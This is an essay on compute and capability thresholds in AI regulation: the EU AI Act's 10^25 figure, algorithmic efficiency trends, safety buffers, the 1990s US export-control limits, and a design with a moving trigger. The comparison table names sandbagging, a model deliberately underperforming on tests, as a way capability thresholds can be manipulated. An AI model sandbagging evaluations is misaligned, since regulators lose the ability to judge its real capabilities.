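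The AI Act contains both kinds of limit. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These bans apply regardless of a system's power, so cheaper or better models don't make them obsolete. The list can still be incomplete, and an amending law added new prohibitions in July 2026.

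A ban is enough on its own if someone can notice a violation and stop it. Regulators can order a company to end social scoring, but they can't undo a mass poisoning, so a ban on mass poisoning needs a trigger that forces action before it happens. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* defines a "red line" as a capability that is unacceptable whatever mitigations the developer adds. A red line also needs an earlier trigger, so someone has to test whether a model is close to it.

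### Ordinary models above the limit

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a fixed trigger. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The US executive order required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations and share their red teaming results, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

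Few models were above either limit at first. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 operations and a handful of others probably had. No developer had reported a model above 10^26. But the computation used in training had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would be 64 times as big after three years, and a model that only just crossed the old limit would be far behind the frontier.

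Crossing the limit also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and computing power per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. On that trend, the same run would cost about $1.75 million after four years, which many more companies could afford.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules on systemic risk. In July 2025, they warned that the EU's limit of 10^25 operations "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models", since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected similar growth for the higher limit of 10^26 operations, from 10 models above it by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. As of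 April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU limit in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

If a regulator has enough staff to examine 15 models a year thoroughly and the number that meet the threshold grows to 150, it must either examine each one superficially or use another criterion to choose among them.

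### Capable models below the limit

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, a twenty-seventh as much. A developer could then train a model as capable as one the law was meant to cover and stay far below the limit.

Estimates of the rate vary. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at six times a year.

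| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years to match a 10^25 model | Time until a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit is out by a factor of almost six after three years.

A training limit also doesn't count the computation used to run a model. In the mathematics experiment that Davidson and colleagues described, choosing the best of 100 answers improved results as much as 26 times more training computation would have. On that kind of task, a model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations could today match one trained with 10^25, without any improvement in algorithms. The gain may be much smaller on tasks where the best answer is hard to identify. The Code partly addresses this by listing run-time computation among the triggers a developer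 might choose for its lighter tests.

Specialised models can be far below the limit from the start. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein structures, generally need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose models. The US order therefore had a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Heim and Koessler doubted that such a limit made sense, because data quality matters more for these tools and because many developers could afford to exceed it.

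### Which way to move the number

These two failures call for opposite corrections. If efficiency triples each year, a regulator that wants to keep catching the same capability must lower the limit from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 over three years. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, catching only the most advanced models requires raising the limit to about 6 × 10^26 over the same period, more than 1,700 times the lowered limit.

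The choice depends on what the limit is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the EU's compute figure should follow the frontier. The Berkeley limits concern how much a model helps an attacker, and a model that gives a novice dangerous help is just as helpful after better models appear. A regulator that raises the compute figure because the frontier has moved is using a moving baseline, and the risk from models below that figure can grow.

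A regulator doesn't have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as a maximum, because defenders may get better at coping with a given capability, or fewer people may want to misuse it. Evidence that models above the limit are less dangerous than regulators feared would be a reason to raise it. Unlike better algorithms, cheaper chips don't make any model more capable, but they let more developers reach the limit. A regulator that raises the limit only to spare those developers is accepting more risk.

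The limit could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at the computation used for the largest model, or at a tenth of that. If the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the second rule would set the limit at 5 × 10^25. Such a limit would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a single huge training run could release every smaller model from scrutiny at once.

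### A buffer of one order of magnitude

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" to a compute threshold. Regulators who believed that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations would set the limit at 10^25. The buffer would account for post-training enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

A tenfold buffer is plausible but not especially cautious. It would cover the smaller gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated, but not the largest. Heim and Koessler expected enhancements to improve gradually and thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They wrote this in mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so their expectation deserves less confidence now.

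Heim and Koessler treat falling training costs as a separate reason to update the limit. If nobody updates it, the buffer has to cover falling costs too. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold buffer lasts about two years. If a new enhancement has already used up a factor of five, the remaining factor of two lasts less than eight months, or less than five months if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

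A buffer that a regulator adds once is still part of a fixed limit, because its size doesn't depend on the date of the next review. The buffer also lowers the limit, so more harmless models are caught by it.

### How US export limits kept rising

In the 1990s, the United States used a numerical limit to control exports of a fast-improving technology. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries including China and Russia. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers reached it.

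| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in these countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and more than ninefold in the last two. Before one of the increases took effect, Apple was able to advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as one the US government considered a weapon.

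With these increases, the government was mostly conceding that it had lost control of the slower machines. Buyers could get comparable computers elsewhere, so refusing a licence no longer kept the capability from them. Raising the limit let officials concentrate on the fastest machines, which were still scarce, and spared exporters pointless paperwork, but the newly exempt computers were still just as useful for designing weapons.

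Raising the limit also did not guarantee control of the machines above it. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many slower computers together to exceed the limit. It later criticised the case for the 190,000 MTOPS limit because the government had not fully analysed the military uses it would allow. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

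The comparison with AI is imperfect. An export limit restricts who may buy a machine, while the EU's compute threshold determines which developers must assess their models. Raising the EU threshold would end the obligation to look for dangers in some models, but would not itself release any. This would matter little if the Commission raised the threshold because models of that size had proved harmless, but if it did so only because such models had become common, it would be making the same concession the United States made.

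### What a fixed number does well

A compute threshold is easy to check. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so a developer would need about 5,300 of them for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented that many chips without knowing anything about the model's design. An uplift study, by contrast, can take months, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to the model.

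A fixed compute limit is also predictable. Under the AI Act, developers are expected to know before training ends whether they will exceed the limit, because they have to reserve computing power well in advance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that they will. With a capability threshold, a developer may not know which rules apply until it has built and tested the model.

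Commercial pressure has less effect on a number in a law than on a company's own description of a dangerous capability, which the company can reword. Developers also can't easily evade a limit on training computation by using less of it, because with the same algorithms they would get a weaker model. However, they can manipulate a benchmark score without giving up anything useful.

Developers still have some room to manipulate the total, because someone has to decide which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for the main training run and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total exceeds the EU limit, but the main run alone does not. Under a recital in the AI Act, both count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That simplification looks riskier now that developers do much more training after the main run. For example,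 the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was important enough to announce publicly.

Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56 on a scale from −2, strongly disagree, to 2, strongly agree) and that thresholds should be future-proof (1.47). A compute threshold is easy to verify but hard to future-proof. The experts leaned against having a single compute threshold (−0.53).

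The survey also found that participants from companies slightly disagreed with using compute thresholds to choose which systems need further scrutiny (−0.17), while other participants agreed (0.79). Companies may be right that compute is a poor proxy for risk, but they also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny.

| Design | Verification | Predictability | Decay | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
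| Prohibited outcome or practice | Often possible only after a violation | High | Slow, though new harms need new bans | Disputes about what the ban covers |
| Fixed compute threshold | Cheap, using training records or cloud usage | High | Fast, in both directions | Training stages that don't count, and extra computation at run time |
| Compute threshold tied to the largest model | Cheap, if developers report their largest runs | Moderate, because it depends on competitors | Follows the frontier but stops catching older dangers | One huge training run raises it for everyone |
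| Capability threshold with a margin | Slow, and requires access to the model | Lower, because it depends on test results | Slow, if the margin lasts until the next review | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, or a convenient choice of limit or margin |

### The unused power to change the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

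Governments have been asking for a change to the EU's threshold for AI models with systemic risk since before the rules applied. In January 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France wanted an update by 2 August that year. In August, MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to contest their classification.

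The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that it still hadn't committed to an update. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25, after about 18 months of requests to change it.

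The Act has other ways to correct a wrong classification. A developer above the limit can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may consider the number of users when it does so, and this power is the only part of the system that responds directly to wider access. But developers below the limit don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission must first find out that such a model is dangerous.

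The scientific panel could help with that. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Commission appointed the experts in June 2026, and that in November they discussed how to begin work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. It does not list the compute threshold as a topic.

### A fixed outcome with a moving trigger

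A combined design would fix the intolerable outcome in law and let a regulator move the trigger. The EU has partly done this. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) points out that legislators deliberately left the detailed obligations for general-purpose models to the Code of Practice instead of fixing them in the Act. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules on such models. The Code requires a margin, but the compute threshold that determines who must follow the systemic-risk rules has no time-dependent margin.

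Suppose a law forbids AI from adding more than one expected mass-casualty attack per century. The regulator estimates that a model trained with 10^26 operations using today's methods would reach that level, so it applies a tenfold buffer and sets the trigger at 10^25. It then divides the trigger by three each year to match the gain in efficiency.

After one year, the trigger is about 3.3 × 10^24 and more developers have models above it. This is acceptable if those developers only have to run an inexpensive benchmark and report the score, with a full evaluation for models that score highly. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute this way, as a first filter, and letting developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If every model above the trigger needed an eight-week laboratory trial, the design would soon become unworkable.

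Suppose ministers ask the regulator to raise the trigger because local companies find the rules expensive. Because the acceptable risk is fixed at one attack per century, the cost to companies is not a sufficient reason. The ministers would have to show that the newly exempt models don't push the risk above that limit, perhaps because suppliers have started screening DNA orders.

Pressure would then shift to the assumptions behind the trigger. An official who wanted a higher trigger could assume that efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, which would make the trigger more than three times as high after three years. The regulator should therefore publish its assumptions and have someone independent check them. Otherwise the stated outcome could stay the same while the actual limit rose.

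Wider access is harder to handle, because a trigger based only on training efficiency would miss the extra attackers that falling prices can bring. The regulator could add a second trigger based on the number of users, a combination that Heim and Koessler also mention, but nobody knows that number before release. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to assume wide access from the start.

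The moving trigger could also fail because nobody moves it, as the EU's experience suggests. A rule that lowers the trigger automatically avoids this. If the AI Act had aimed at a fixed level of capability and divided its compute trigger by three each year from August 2024, the trigger would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2026 without another decision. Developers would have lost little predictability, because they could have looked up each year's figure in advance.

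An automatic rule will sometimes be wrong. If efficiency improves more slowly than expected, some developers will run unnecessary tests until the regulator raises the trigger again. If it improves faster, a developer may publish a dangerous open-weight model without testing it, and the release can't be undone. The regulator should therefore choose a rate towards the fast end of the estimates and require evidence before lowering it.
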